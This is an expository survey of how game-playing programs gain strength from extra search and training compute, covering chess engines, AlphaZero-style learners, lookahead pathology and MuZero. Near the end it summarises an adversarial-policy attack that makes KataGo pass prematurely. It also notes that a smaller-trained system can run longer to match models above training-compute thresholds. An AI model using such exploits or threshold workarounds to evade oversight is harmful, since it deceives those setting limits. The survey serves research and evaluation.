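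Suppose the shallower version makes a losing mistake on 2 per cent of its moves and the deeper one on 1 per cent. Over 100 moves, the shallower version would make at least one such mistake in 87 per cent of games and the deeper one in 63 per cent. Over 10 moves, those figures would fall to 18 and 10 per cent, and most games would contain no losing mistake by either side. The deeper version makes half as many losing mistakes per move in both cases, but it has much less opportunity to benefit in the shorter game.

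Fierz expected no decline of this kind in chess, where perhaps 100 moves pass before the databases matter. Fritz's gains from deeper search fell even with the databases turned off, so diminishing returns in chess must have another source.

*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) contrasts the apparently constant gains from deeper search in chess with declining gains in Othello and checkers. It argues that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs searching nine plies or fewer make so many errors that the effect is hidden. Long games also help hide it, because even a small difference in error rates is likely to affect the result over 65 moves. A companion study of all three games, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997), calls the apparently constant gains in chess misleading.

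Heinz re-analysed the published self-play matches, including those in checkers and Othello, and concluded that none had given confident evidence of diminishing returns. Fierz's longer matches have since provided that evidence for checkers. The reported decline in returns for Othello may well be real, but it rests on weaker data.

### From plies to doublings

Someone deciding whether to buy a faster machine needs the gain per doubling of compute, because nobody can buy a ply directly. If each ply multiplies the work by b, a ply takes log₂ b doublings, so

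gain per doubling = gain per ply / log₂ b.

With well-ordered alpha-beta search, the effective branching factor b is about 6, so searching one ply deeper takes about 2.58 doublings of computation. A gain of 200 points per ply is then about 77 points per doubling, and Belle's original gain of 246 points per ply is about 95. At the same ratio, Zugzwang's 109 points per doubling would equal about 280 points per ply, more than any of the fixed-depth experiments found.

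The multiplier on computation for each extra ply varies widely between programs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth*, Ed Schröder put it at roughly 2 for ProDeo, so one more ply takes one doubling of computation. In newer programs a ply takes even less. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester known as fastgm played Komodo 9.3 against itself with one side given twice as much time, and each doubling added about 1.8 plies.

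In these matches, successive doublings of thinking time gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The side with less time had 10 seconds a game in the first match and 1,280 seconds in the last, plus a small addition per move. The tester used 1,500 openings, each played with both colours, for 3,000 games a match. The last match took about 5,700 hours of thinking time.

The comparison with Belle depends heavily on the unit. Komodo's last doubling added about 27 points per ply, roughly a ninth of Belle's 246, but its 51 points per doubling are more than half of Belle's 95. Most of the apparent drop in the value of a ply arises because an extra ply took less computation for Komodo than for Belle.

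Fritz's gain per doubling also depends on how much each extra ply multiplied the work. If the multiplier was six, the gain fell from 65 points per doubling to 32. If it was three, the gain fell from 107 to 53. The gain halves in both cases if the multiplier stayed the same at every depth. If the multiplier was smaller for later plies, the gain per doubling fell proportionally less than the gain per ply.

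The Chessprogramming wiki also records an objection to comparing equal ply steps. It holds that 6 plies against 5 should be compared with 12 against 10, because both are increases of a fifth. Fritz's last two gains add up to about 176 points for 12 plies against 10, slightly more than the 159 for 6 against 5, so by this standard its returns did not diminish. But going from 10 plies to 12 multiplies the work by b twice, rather than once as in going from 5 to 6.

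### The gain per doubling in Stockfish

In measurements published by Stockfish's developers, doubling the engine's thinking time has added from about 20 to more than 100 Elo points, depending on the conditions.

The high figure comes from small increases in time. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that version 17.1 gained 29 ± 4 points from 20 per cent more time. It takes 3.8 such increases to double the time, so this is a rate of about 110 points per doubling. Versions going back to Stockfish 5 gained between 28 and 39 points from the same increase. The engine became far stronger over that period, but its gain from the extra time did not clearly fall.

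Larger increases in thinking time give smaller gains per doubling. In an older test, a program with 480 seconds a game scored 561 wins, 434 draws and 5 losses against a copy of itself with 60 seconds. That is a lead of 218 Elo points for three doublings, or about 73 points per doubling.

The gain also falls as thinking time grows. In tests of Stockfish 9 in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, doubling the thinking time from 15 seconds for 40 moves was worth 109 points, while doubling it from 20 minutes was worth 45. The first match had 1,000 games but the last had only 100, so the 45-point figure is rough.

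The gain from searching one ply deeper can rise before it falls. When the developers played Stockfish at each depth against itself one ply shallower, the gain rose from 109 points at 5 plies against 4 to 191 at 8 against 7, then fell to 52 at 18 against 17. Someone who had measured only the first eight plies could reasonably have predicted that the gains would keep growing.

### The effect of draws

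Two strong players can draw so often that a real difference between them barely affects the score. A player that wins three games for every one it loses scores 75 per cent and leads by 191 rating points if there are no draws. Its lead falls to 89 points if half the games are drawn, and to 17 if nine tenths are.

The Stockfish developers report that draws between top chess engines of similar strength approach 100 per cent from balanced openings, especially with longer thinking times and powerful hardware. They consider 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing victory, but that result is a lead of only about 60 Elo points. The Elo formula predicts a score from the rating difference alone. In the forum discussion *Elo points gain from doubling time*, H. G. Muller points out that the model loses much of its meaning if conditions at high ratings differ drastically from those at low ones.

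Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from openings that favour one side and having each engine play both sides. The Stockfish developers also use a measure that ignores most draws. They treat the two games from each opening as a pair and calculate

100 × log₁₀[(2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½)].

Pairs that finish level drop out. The result is not in ordinary Elo points, but it depends much less on the choice of openings.

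They applied both measures to matches in which Stockfish 17 played the older Stockfish 14, giving the older version up to eight times as much time. The average improvement in Stockfish 14's results per doubling of its time was:

| Stockfish 17's time per game | Openings | Elo points per doubling | Pair measure per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | balanced | 41 | 64 |
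| 60 seconds | unbalanced | 39 | 57 |
| 60 seconds | balanced | 21 | 52 |

With balanced openings, the Elo gain fell by nearly half between the 10-second and 60-second games, while the pair measure fell by about a fifth. In the 60-second match with the largest time handicap, Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time as Stockfish 17, and 92 per cent of the pairs from balanced openings finished level. Stockfish 17 won three times as many of the remaining pairs as it lost, but led by only 7 Elo points.

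Draws therefore explain perhaps half or more of the decline in these matches, though that share is rough because the two scales are not strictly comparable. Some of the decline seems to have another cause, since the pair measure also fell, but by less.

In the Fritz matches, the deeper player won 4.2 games for each loss when it searched 6 plies against 5, and again at 10 against 9. Its advantage fell from 159 points to 115 between those matches entirely because more games were drawn. In the last two matches, the ratio of wins to losses dropped to about 3, so the extra ply was also helping less in the games that weren't drawn.

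Draws account for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the whole fall from 169 points to 84, depending on whether the calculation changes the draw rate or the ratio of wins to losses first. If the draw rate had stayed at its 7-ply level while the ratio fell as it did, the last gain would have been 117 points instead of 84, so draws account for 33 of the lost points. If the ratio had stayed the same and only the draws had increased, the gain would have fallen from 169 points to 118, so draws account for 51.

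Whether a forecaster should correct for draws depends on the purpose of the forecast. The uncorrected curve is the relevant one for a chess robot whose goal is to win games, because every extra draw is a missed win, whatever its cause. That curve would mislead an overseer who wants to know whether the program's play is still improving, because the rating gain can shrink towards zero while the stronger player still wins several games for each one it loses.

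Stockfish's developers can compare two versions without rating points by measuring how much more time the weaker one needs to draw level. By their figures, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 in 10-second games and 16 times as much in 60-second games. On this measure the newer version's advantage grows with thinking time, although its Elo lead from balanced openings falls from 108 points to 72.

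## Do programs that learn to play follow predictable curves?

The chess experiments varied only run-time compute. For a learning program such as AlphaZero, a forecaster also has to predict how playing strength changes with training compute, and measuring each data point requires training the program as well as playing matches. In several games, Elo rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope differs from game to game.

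### How search trains the network

AlphaZero's tree search starts from its network's move probabilities and estimates of the game's result. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, because it has examined the opponent's possible replies. Training then makes the network imitate the search.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. A search with 800 visits finds a strong reply to A, turns to B, and ends with 600 visits to B and 100 to A. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the visits, 75 per cent for B and 12.5 per cent for A. In similar positions, the next search will try B early and can use the saved visits to look further ahead.

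The final result of the game provides a target for the network's estimate. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's share of visits to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a three-day run of 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. They then trained a larger version for 40 days. It reached 5,185 Elo when it searched for five seconds a move, and 3,055 when the network always played its most probable move without searching.

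A gap of 2,130 rating points means that the network alone would win about five games in a million against the full program. Yet a single pass through the trained network played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated only 89 points higher, even though it used search on 176 graphics processors in these tests.

### Hex on boards of different sizes

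In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. No game can end in a draw, so draws don't compress the ratings as they do in chess. An experimenter can also make the game harder by enlarging the board, without changing the rules.

Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. For each board size, the best snapshot at each level of training compute gives one point on a curve. Each curve starts flat, with the programs playing no better than at random. It then rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute until it reaches perfect play.

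The slope is roughly the same on every board, but the rise begins and ends at higher compute on larger ones. Each step up in board size, such as from 5×5 to 6×6, takes about four times as much compute to start improving on random play and about seven times as much to reach perfect play. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed grows by a factor of about 4,100 for the first improvement and 118,000 for perfect play. A developer whose runs all used too little compute to improve on random play would see no progress, and the eventual rise would look like a jump.

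Because the boards differ in a regular way, Jones could test a harder forecast than extending a single curve. Jones fitted the pattern to small boards only, predicted the curve for a larger board, and compared the prediction with the performance of programs trained on that board. Each additional small board size included in the fit cut the error by a similar factor.

This is probably the most encouraging result for forecasters in research on learning programs, because it means that experiments that use little compute on an easy problem can predict how much compute a harder one will need. Jones made the comparison after all the runs had been done, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance. The large boards also differed from the small ones only in size, and few practical problems have easier versions that differ from them so simply.

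### From a straight line to a power law

A straight line in Elo implies a simple rule about playing strength. Suppose the ratings follow

R = a + b log₁₀ C,

where C is training compute and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. Strength on the Bradley–Terry scale is γ = 10^(R/400), so

γ = 10^(a/400) × C^(b/400).

Strength is therefore proportional to C^α, with α = b/400. This is a power law. In a match between players A and B, the constant cancels, which leaves

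expected score of A = 1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^α).

As long as the line holds, the score depends only on the ratio of the two players' compute, so a program trained with twice its opponent's compute will get the same score whether the budgets are large or small. Neumann and Gros (2022) derive this in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and note that such power laws had sometimes gone unnoticed because researchers plotted Elo ratings.

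In the random-number toy model that Jones repeats, strength equals compute, so α is exactly 1. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove the general form of this result in *When Agents Slow Down* and use it as a reference line for language-model agents. If A makes n independent attempts at a task and B makes m, A has the best attempt with probability n/(n + m), so each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 Elo points and each doubling adds about 120.

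Jones's fitted slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute makes α about 1.25. Doubling compute then adds about 150 points and gives a win rate of 70 per cent, where the toy model predicts 67 per cent. The gap grows with larger increases. For a hundredfold increase, the toy model predicts a gain of 800 points, 200 fewer than the fitted line.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros looked for the same law in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. They trained small networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times with different random seeds, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

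The best agents' strength followed a power law in training compute, with an exponent (α) of 0.55 in both games. Their Elo rating rose by 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 66 per doubling, which is less than half the slope in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slopes differ. The games were different, and Jones increased the networks' depth and width together, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

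A computer program can play Connect Four perfectly, so researchers could check where the line ended. It stayed straight until the agents came within about ten points of the perfect player, and then went flat. In chess and Go, nobody knows how strong a perfect player would be, so a forecaster can't tell how much longer the line will stay straight.

They also varied network size N while giving every network plenty of training. Strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. If strength also grows as C^0.55, where C is compute, the best network size for a given amount of compute must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. Ten times the compute therefore requires a network about four times as large, and the sizes of the best agents matched this prediction.

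The size rule matters because someone who had watched only one network level off would predict too small a gain from more compute. Any single network improves quickly at first and then levels off, and a fixed compute budget is best used by stopping training well before then. The straight line joins the best results from many networks, and those results come from larger networks as the budget grows.

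Elo ratings might also exaggerate progress if the agents had merely learned to beat each other. To test this, Neumann and Gros recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games that involved the perfect player or versions of it weakened by added randomness. The exponent for network size hardly changed.

Prediction error on random games would not have shown the Connect Four networks' progress. When Neumann and Gros tested the networks on positions from such games, the error in predicting the winner barely changed with network size and eventually got worse, even as the ratings rose. Random games contain many positions that good players never reach. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) later found that larger networks did predict the winner better on positions from the agents' own games.

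The later paper also proposes an explanation for the power law. Some positions, mostly early ones, come up in game after game, while most hardly ever recur. The frequency of the nth most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Networks learn the common positions best, and larger networks learn more of the rare ones, so each increase in size adds knowledge of rarer positions, which is less useful. When the researchers changed how randomly the agents chose their moves, the frequency pattern and the slope of the rating curve changed together, which supports the explanation. It may also explain why the largest networks played worse than smaller ones at Oware and Checkers, where positions near the end of the game are unusually common.

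### Trading training for search

Jones found that in Hex, increasing training compute tenfold makes up for cutting run-time compute by a factor of about fifteen. A program that examines 100 positions per move would play about as well as one that examines 1,500 but had a tenth of the training compute.

Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the compute used to train the less-trained program and P the compute it will use for all the moves it ever makes. Training ten times as much and using a fifteenth of the compute per move takes 10T + P/15 instead of T + P, which is less once P exceeds about 9.6 times T. More training is therefore probably the better choice for a developer with millions of users, but a developer planning one important match should put the extra compute into search.

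Training and search can replace each other only within limits. A program must search at least one position, so once it searches only one, more training can't reduce its search any further. Jones also found that a single trained network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as its run-time compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the upper part of that curve, fifteen times more search no longer makes up for having only a tenth of the training.

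A recent chess system has a similar curve. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style network in two and a half days on eight graphics cards, for a rental cost of $43.20, and then rated it with different amounts of search:

| Positions searched per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none (network alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
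| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

If playing without search counts as examining one position, the first step, to 100 positions, covers two tenfold increases and adds about 400 points for each. The next three tenfold increases add roughly 470, 190 and 140 points. The gains clearly shrink at the top, although more frequent draws probably account for some of this. It is unclear whether the first gains were smaller than the 470 that followed, because the rating at 100 positions differed by 128 points depending on which search limit Braun set for the opponent, Stockfish.

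Braun also trained a network 13 times smaller to imitate the full one. With 100,000 positions per move, it reached a rating of 2,873, still below the full network's rating at 1,000 positions. The smaller network used about seven times as much arithmetic per move, but the extra search didn't make up for what it had failed to learn.

How much search helps also depends on the kind of program. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so a run-time curve measured on one wouldn't have predicted the other's.

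The exchange rate between training and run-time compute matters to overseers because some rules for AI systems apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and a system below the limit may match one above it by running for longer. The rate in language models looks similar to the one in Hex. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that took the larger model 111,300, or about 14 times as many. This is close to Jones's rate for Hex, but the match may be luck, since MIRI's figure rests on one comparison on one test. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times the run-time compute is often worth between three and ten times the training compute, a range that includes Jones's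 rate of about seven.

### Forecasting a hundred times beyond the data

Jones, and Neumann and Gros, mostly described curves they had already measured. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well such curves predict much larger training runs. Its agents learn by trial and error, without any search, and play two single-player video games, the shooting game Starpilot and the exploration and survival game Craftax.

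A single-player game has no opponent, so the researchers created contests by running two agents on the same 1,024 levels. The agent with the higher score on a level wins it, and the share of levels won gives an Elo difference. The researchers fitted a straight line to runs that used between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, then trained agents with ten and a hundred times as many operations as the largest of those runs.

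| Game | Fitted gain per tenfold | Training operations | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 241 | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 241 | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 224 | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 224 | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At ten times the compute, the forecasts were off by 41 points in one game and 45 in the other, in opposite directions. At a hundred times, they were about 80 points too high in both games, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation. An agent that matched the forecast would have beaten the real one on 61 per cent of levels.

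In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in computation added much less than the fitted 224 points, because the actual rating was above the line at 10¹⁸ operations and below it at 10¹⁹. Among agents whose network size came from the fitted rule at both budgets, the gain was about 123 points, little more than half the forecast. In Starpilot, it was about 210 points of the expected 241. One further step can't show whether these curves are bending, but it would be risky to use the old slope to forecast the next tenfold increase.

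Forecasts of the raw game score did much worse. In Craftax, a straight line didn't fit the existing scores, and its prediction at ten times the compute was far off. Rewards in these games come in uneven steps, whereas Elo depends only on which agent did better. But nobody could have inferred from a predicted Elo rating of 2,267 that the largest Craftax run would score 54.0 per cent on the game's benchmark, against a previous published best of 20.6 per cent.

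The overall trend was smooth, but which of two Craftax networks performed better changed twice. The larger network beat the smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost at 3 × 10¹⁴, and was ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were replacing one skill, fighting enemies, with a more rewarding one, finding the way into a dungeon. Swapping skills needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more of the game with the same compute. For this reason, they left the smallest Craftax budget out of the fit for the best training settings. They also doubt that every game has a scaling law.

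### What a forecaster needs

All these forecasts depended on many small training runs of the same method. The slopes are too different for a forecaster to borrow one from another game:

| System | Elo per tenfold training compute | Elo per doubling | Score against an opponent with half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 66 | 59% |
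| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 73 | 60% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 67 | 60% |

A developer who used Hex's slope to forecast Connect Four would expect a 200-point gain from 2.5 times the compute, but that gain would take about eight times.

The runs have to cover several network sizes, since the straight line joins the best of them, and the forecaster has to repeat them with different seeds to tell real differences from luck. Training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, have to suit each budget. Otherwise a large run may fall below the curve only because its settings were poor. Without such a series of runs, it can be unclear what would improve a program, as Braun's chess project shows. Further training of the finished network led to a plateau, and a larger network caught up with it but didn't pass it in the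 time available. Braun expects more training to add tens of points, not hundreds, but can't yet say whether a larger network, deeper search during training or fresher games would do better.

A full series of trial runs can take a lot of compute. To find good settings, Zheng and colleagues tried seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes at each compute budget. At 10¹⁷ operations per run, those 196 combinations take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations before any repeats, twice the compute of a single run at the largest scale they forecast. They were testing the method as well as using it, and a developer could manage with a search over fewer settings. The search is easier to justify when the planned run is thousands of times larger than the trials, but the forecast then has to extrapolate further from the data.

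To forecast its own gains from training, an agent would also need results from networks of other sizes, because the training curve is based on them. It would need either its developers' records of those runs or enough compute to train the smaller networks itself.

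## When does more search or compute fail to help?

Nearly all the curves measured on chess engines and learning programs kept rising, even where the gains shrank. In some games, though, extra compute leaves a program no stronger or makes it play worse. Forecasters who have only the early part of such a curve may not foresee the plateau or decline.

### How searching deeper can produce worse moves

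Around 1980, Beal and Nau independently discovered artificial games in which minimax chooses worse moves the deeper it searches. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) traces the problem to positions in which every move loses. Suppose a program has two moves, and its evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10 per cent of the time. If both moves lose, a single mistaken evaluation makes the position look won, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Evaluating the position directly would carry only a 10 per cent chance of error. If both moves win, the position looks lost only when both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If only one move wins, the chance of error is 9 per cent.

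Taking the maximum does harm because the move with the highest evaluation is often the one that the evaluation function has overrated most. With ten losing moves instead of two, the chance that at least one looks like a win is 65 per cent, and with 35 it is over 97 per cent.

These errors can build up as the search gets deeper. Suppose every position offers two moves, and only one of them wins when the player to move can win. If the evaluation function is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a two-ply search will be wrong about 17 per cent of the time, a four-ply search about 27 per cent and a six-ply search about 36 per cent.

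Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a game that Judea Pearl devised to study search efficiency. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board.

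Nau also simulated a variant with the same moves and evaluation function but a different way of marking the squares. Each branch of the game tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a square is marked 1 if the numbers on the path to it have a positive sum. Positions that share most of their path therefore tend to have similar prospects, which isn't true in Pearl's game.

The table shows how often minimax picks the winning move with 14 moves left, when one of its two available moves wins and the other loses. Guessing at random would be right half the time.

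| Search depth (plies) | Pearl's game | Nau's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a twelve-ply search does no better than chance. Deeper searches choose worse moves even though they evaluate positions closer to the end of the game, where the evaluation function is much more accurate. With three moves left, a one-ply search is right 95 per cent of the time.

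A forecaster would have seen the decline early, since the second ply already does harm. But the forecaster would have had no reason to expect, from the first twelve measurements, that the thirteenth ply would make the program perfect. It does so because the search then gets close enough to the end of the game for the count of 1s to determine the result.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Using simulated games, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that pathology was worst when positions had many possible moves, when nearby positions had little similarity in value, and when the evaluation function could give only a few different scores.

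Coarse scores matter because minimax discards extreme values at every level of the tree. If only a few scores are possible, just two may be left after a few levels, as Luštrek (2008) explains in *Pathology in heuristic search*. More moves per position speed this up, because each level then discards a larger share of the values.

Three features of chess help keep deeper search from making play worse, even though the large number of moves in most positions should make that more likely. Nearby positions have similar values, since a player who is a rook ahead will still be ahead after most sensible moves. Chess engines also use finely graded scores, and games can end at almost any point. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made its play worse with the function that recognised wins only at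 the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

Deeper search can lead to worse decisions in some positions, which are called pathological. In the two chess endgames that Nau and colleagues tested, deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological. In the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player, 19.7 per cent of positions were pathological. In a modified version of the African game kalah, pathology occurred throughout the game when there were enough moves per position. An average gain of 100 rating points per ply can therefore include many positions in which the extra ply does harm.

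An ideal agent would never expect free computation to worsen its choice, because it could always ignore the result. Minimax lacks this safeguard because it treats every evaluation at the end of its search as exact. Zuckerman and colleagues modified it to track how likely each value is to be wrong, and to keep the direct evaluation of a position wherever searching further would be less reliable. In Pearl's game, with an evaluation function that was wrong 20 per cent of the time, the modified program made over 20 per cent more correct choices than ordinary minimax at depth seven. Pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse choices, is therefore partly a fault in how a program uses its compute, and a better algorithm can change how performance varies with compute.

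### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Monte Carlo tree search can also have this problem, even though it averages its results instead of taking maxima and minima.

One study generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. When the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move throws it away with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at 1 only one does. The study also used Stockfish, a chess engine, to estimate the critical rate in tens of thousands of chess positions, and it was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of them.

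For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan created 500 games and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations, with each iteration adding one position to the search tree. They drew the evaluations from the scores Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. Then they compared how often each search found a winning move with how often a 10-iteration search did.

Longer searches did worse at a critical rate of 1, regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, the decline was clearest when there were many moves per position and the search spread its effort widely among them, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

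Averaging fails in these games because the positions far below a good move look much like those far below a bad one. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the proportion of positions that the program can win changes with depth as follows:

| Plies below the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
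| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A search that spreads its effort evenly adds more and more of these deep positions to its averages, until it can hardly distinguish the two moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen even with perfect evaluations, provided the search explores widely enough. Earlier theory guarantees that the method eventually finds the best move, but in the worst case the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

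A search may choose well with a tree of 100 positions but worse with one of 10,000, so a forecaster who tested only small trees could wrongly expect larger ones to help. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring performance across a range of search budgets before using the method on a new problem.

Their results come from artificial games with a fixed critical rate, whereas in chess the rate varies widely between positions. They leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications. The effect depends on the game's structure as well as the search method, since Monte Carlo tree search showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game.

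### Larger networks that play worse

More training compute can also make a system worse. Neumann and Gros studied AlphaZero-style networks in four games. Larger networks played better in Connect Four and Pentago, but in checkers and Oware, playing strength rose as a power law with network size up to a point and then abruptly started to fall.

Neumann and Gros trained another set of Oware agents with different settings, and these reached higher ratings, so the first set still had room to improve. The falling curve therefore can't be explained by the agents reaching perfect play, as they nearly did in Connect Four. Perfect play would only have made the curve level off.

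They looked for the cause in the positions that come up during training. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same small set of positions. There are only 1,728 ways to arrange three seeds on an Oware board. The hundred most common Oware positions all come from the opening, but more than 80 per cent of those ranked from about 160th onwards come from near the end of the game.

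Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks predicted the result better from late positions but worse from early ones. Networks tend to learn common positions first, so a small network learns mostly openings, while a larger one can also learn late positions. The gain was worth less than the loss, because late positions have so few continuations that search can find the right move without much help, while mistakes in the opening are far more damaging.

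The largest network seems to have learned the openings and then forgotten them. Its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the correct prediction for an opening changes as the players improve, whereas a nearly finished game has the same result however well they play. The network has to keep relearning the openings and may get stuck predicting only the endings well.

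This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing all the late turns from the training data doesn't solve the problem in Oware, and the evidence from checkers is less clear.

The ratings showed no sign of the coming decline, so anyone who extended the power law from the smaller networks would have predicted a gain from the next increase in size. Measuring the error on opening positions separately might have revealed the problem sooner, since that error grew with network size. But a developer would have needed a reason to measure it separately, and the average error over all positions could hide the increase.

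### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, so it can compute exactly where any series of moves leads. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, instead learns a model of the game and searches with it. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested how much MuZero gained from longer searches.

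MuZero learned Go using 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Its play kept improving as search time increased to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long, and it matched AlphaZero's search, which uses the exact rules of the game.

On 57 Atari video games, MuZero's average score rose slightly as search increased to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and dipped a little with longer searches. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. It also played well with a single simulation, when it followed its network's first choice.

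Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. If a model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five steps in a row right about 90 per cent of the time, but 20 steps only about 67 per cent. A deeper search would then use more of its computation on situations that could never arise.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games, together with a network that turned the model's predictions back into pictures of the board or screen. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the predictions followed the real games closely despite some mistakes. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong blurred or disappeared. The model was trained to predict only five steps ahead, and in Atari its predictions became much less accurate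 beyond that.

MuZero's play kept improving with more simulations in the two board games, but in Ms. Pac-Man it got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues found that moderate search could compensate for the model's errors, but very large search trees could not.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the plateau may also have occurred because, by the end of training, MuZero's network had already learned most of what it could from search. In that case, even a perfect model would add little. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise found that search during play helped only slightly in most of the tasks tested, but was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum.

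A forecaster who used MuZero's Go curve to predict the algorithm's gains on Atari would have been badly wrong. The early part of the Atari curve was a better guide, because the gains were already small before they stopped. The forecaster would also find the plateau by running longer searches on the existing machine.

### Opponents that exploit the program

Search can help a program a lot against most opponents and much less against one that targets its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program, by an adversary trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo's strongest network. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but its strange moves cause KataGo's network to pass too early, when the adversary is ahead on points.

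The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary won only 15 per cent if it predicted replies using KataGo's network alone, but 88 per cent if it also simulated KataGo's search.

The same eight-position search therefore removed most of one attacker's wins but few of the other's. These results can't be extended to the thousands of positions that a Go program may examine in a serious game, but they show that the measured benefit of search depends on how well the attacker accounts for the search.

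Matches between copies of KataGo would probably not reveal this weakness, because neither copy would play the adversary's bizarre strategy. Self-play ratings could rise smoothly with search while the program remained easy to exploit. To find out whether more compute will make a system harder to defeat, an overseer would have to test it against attackers that account for the extra compute.

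## Have game-playing systems ever jumped?

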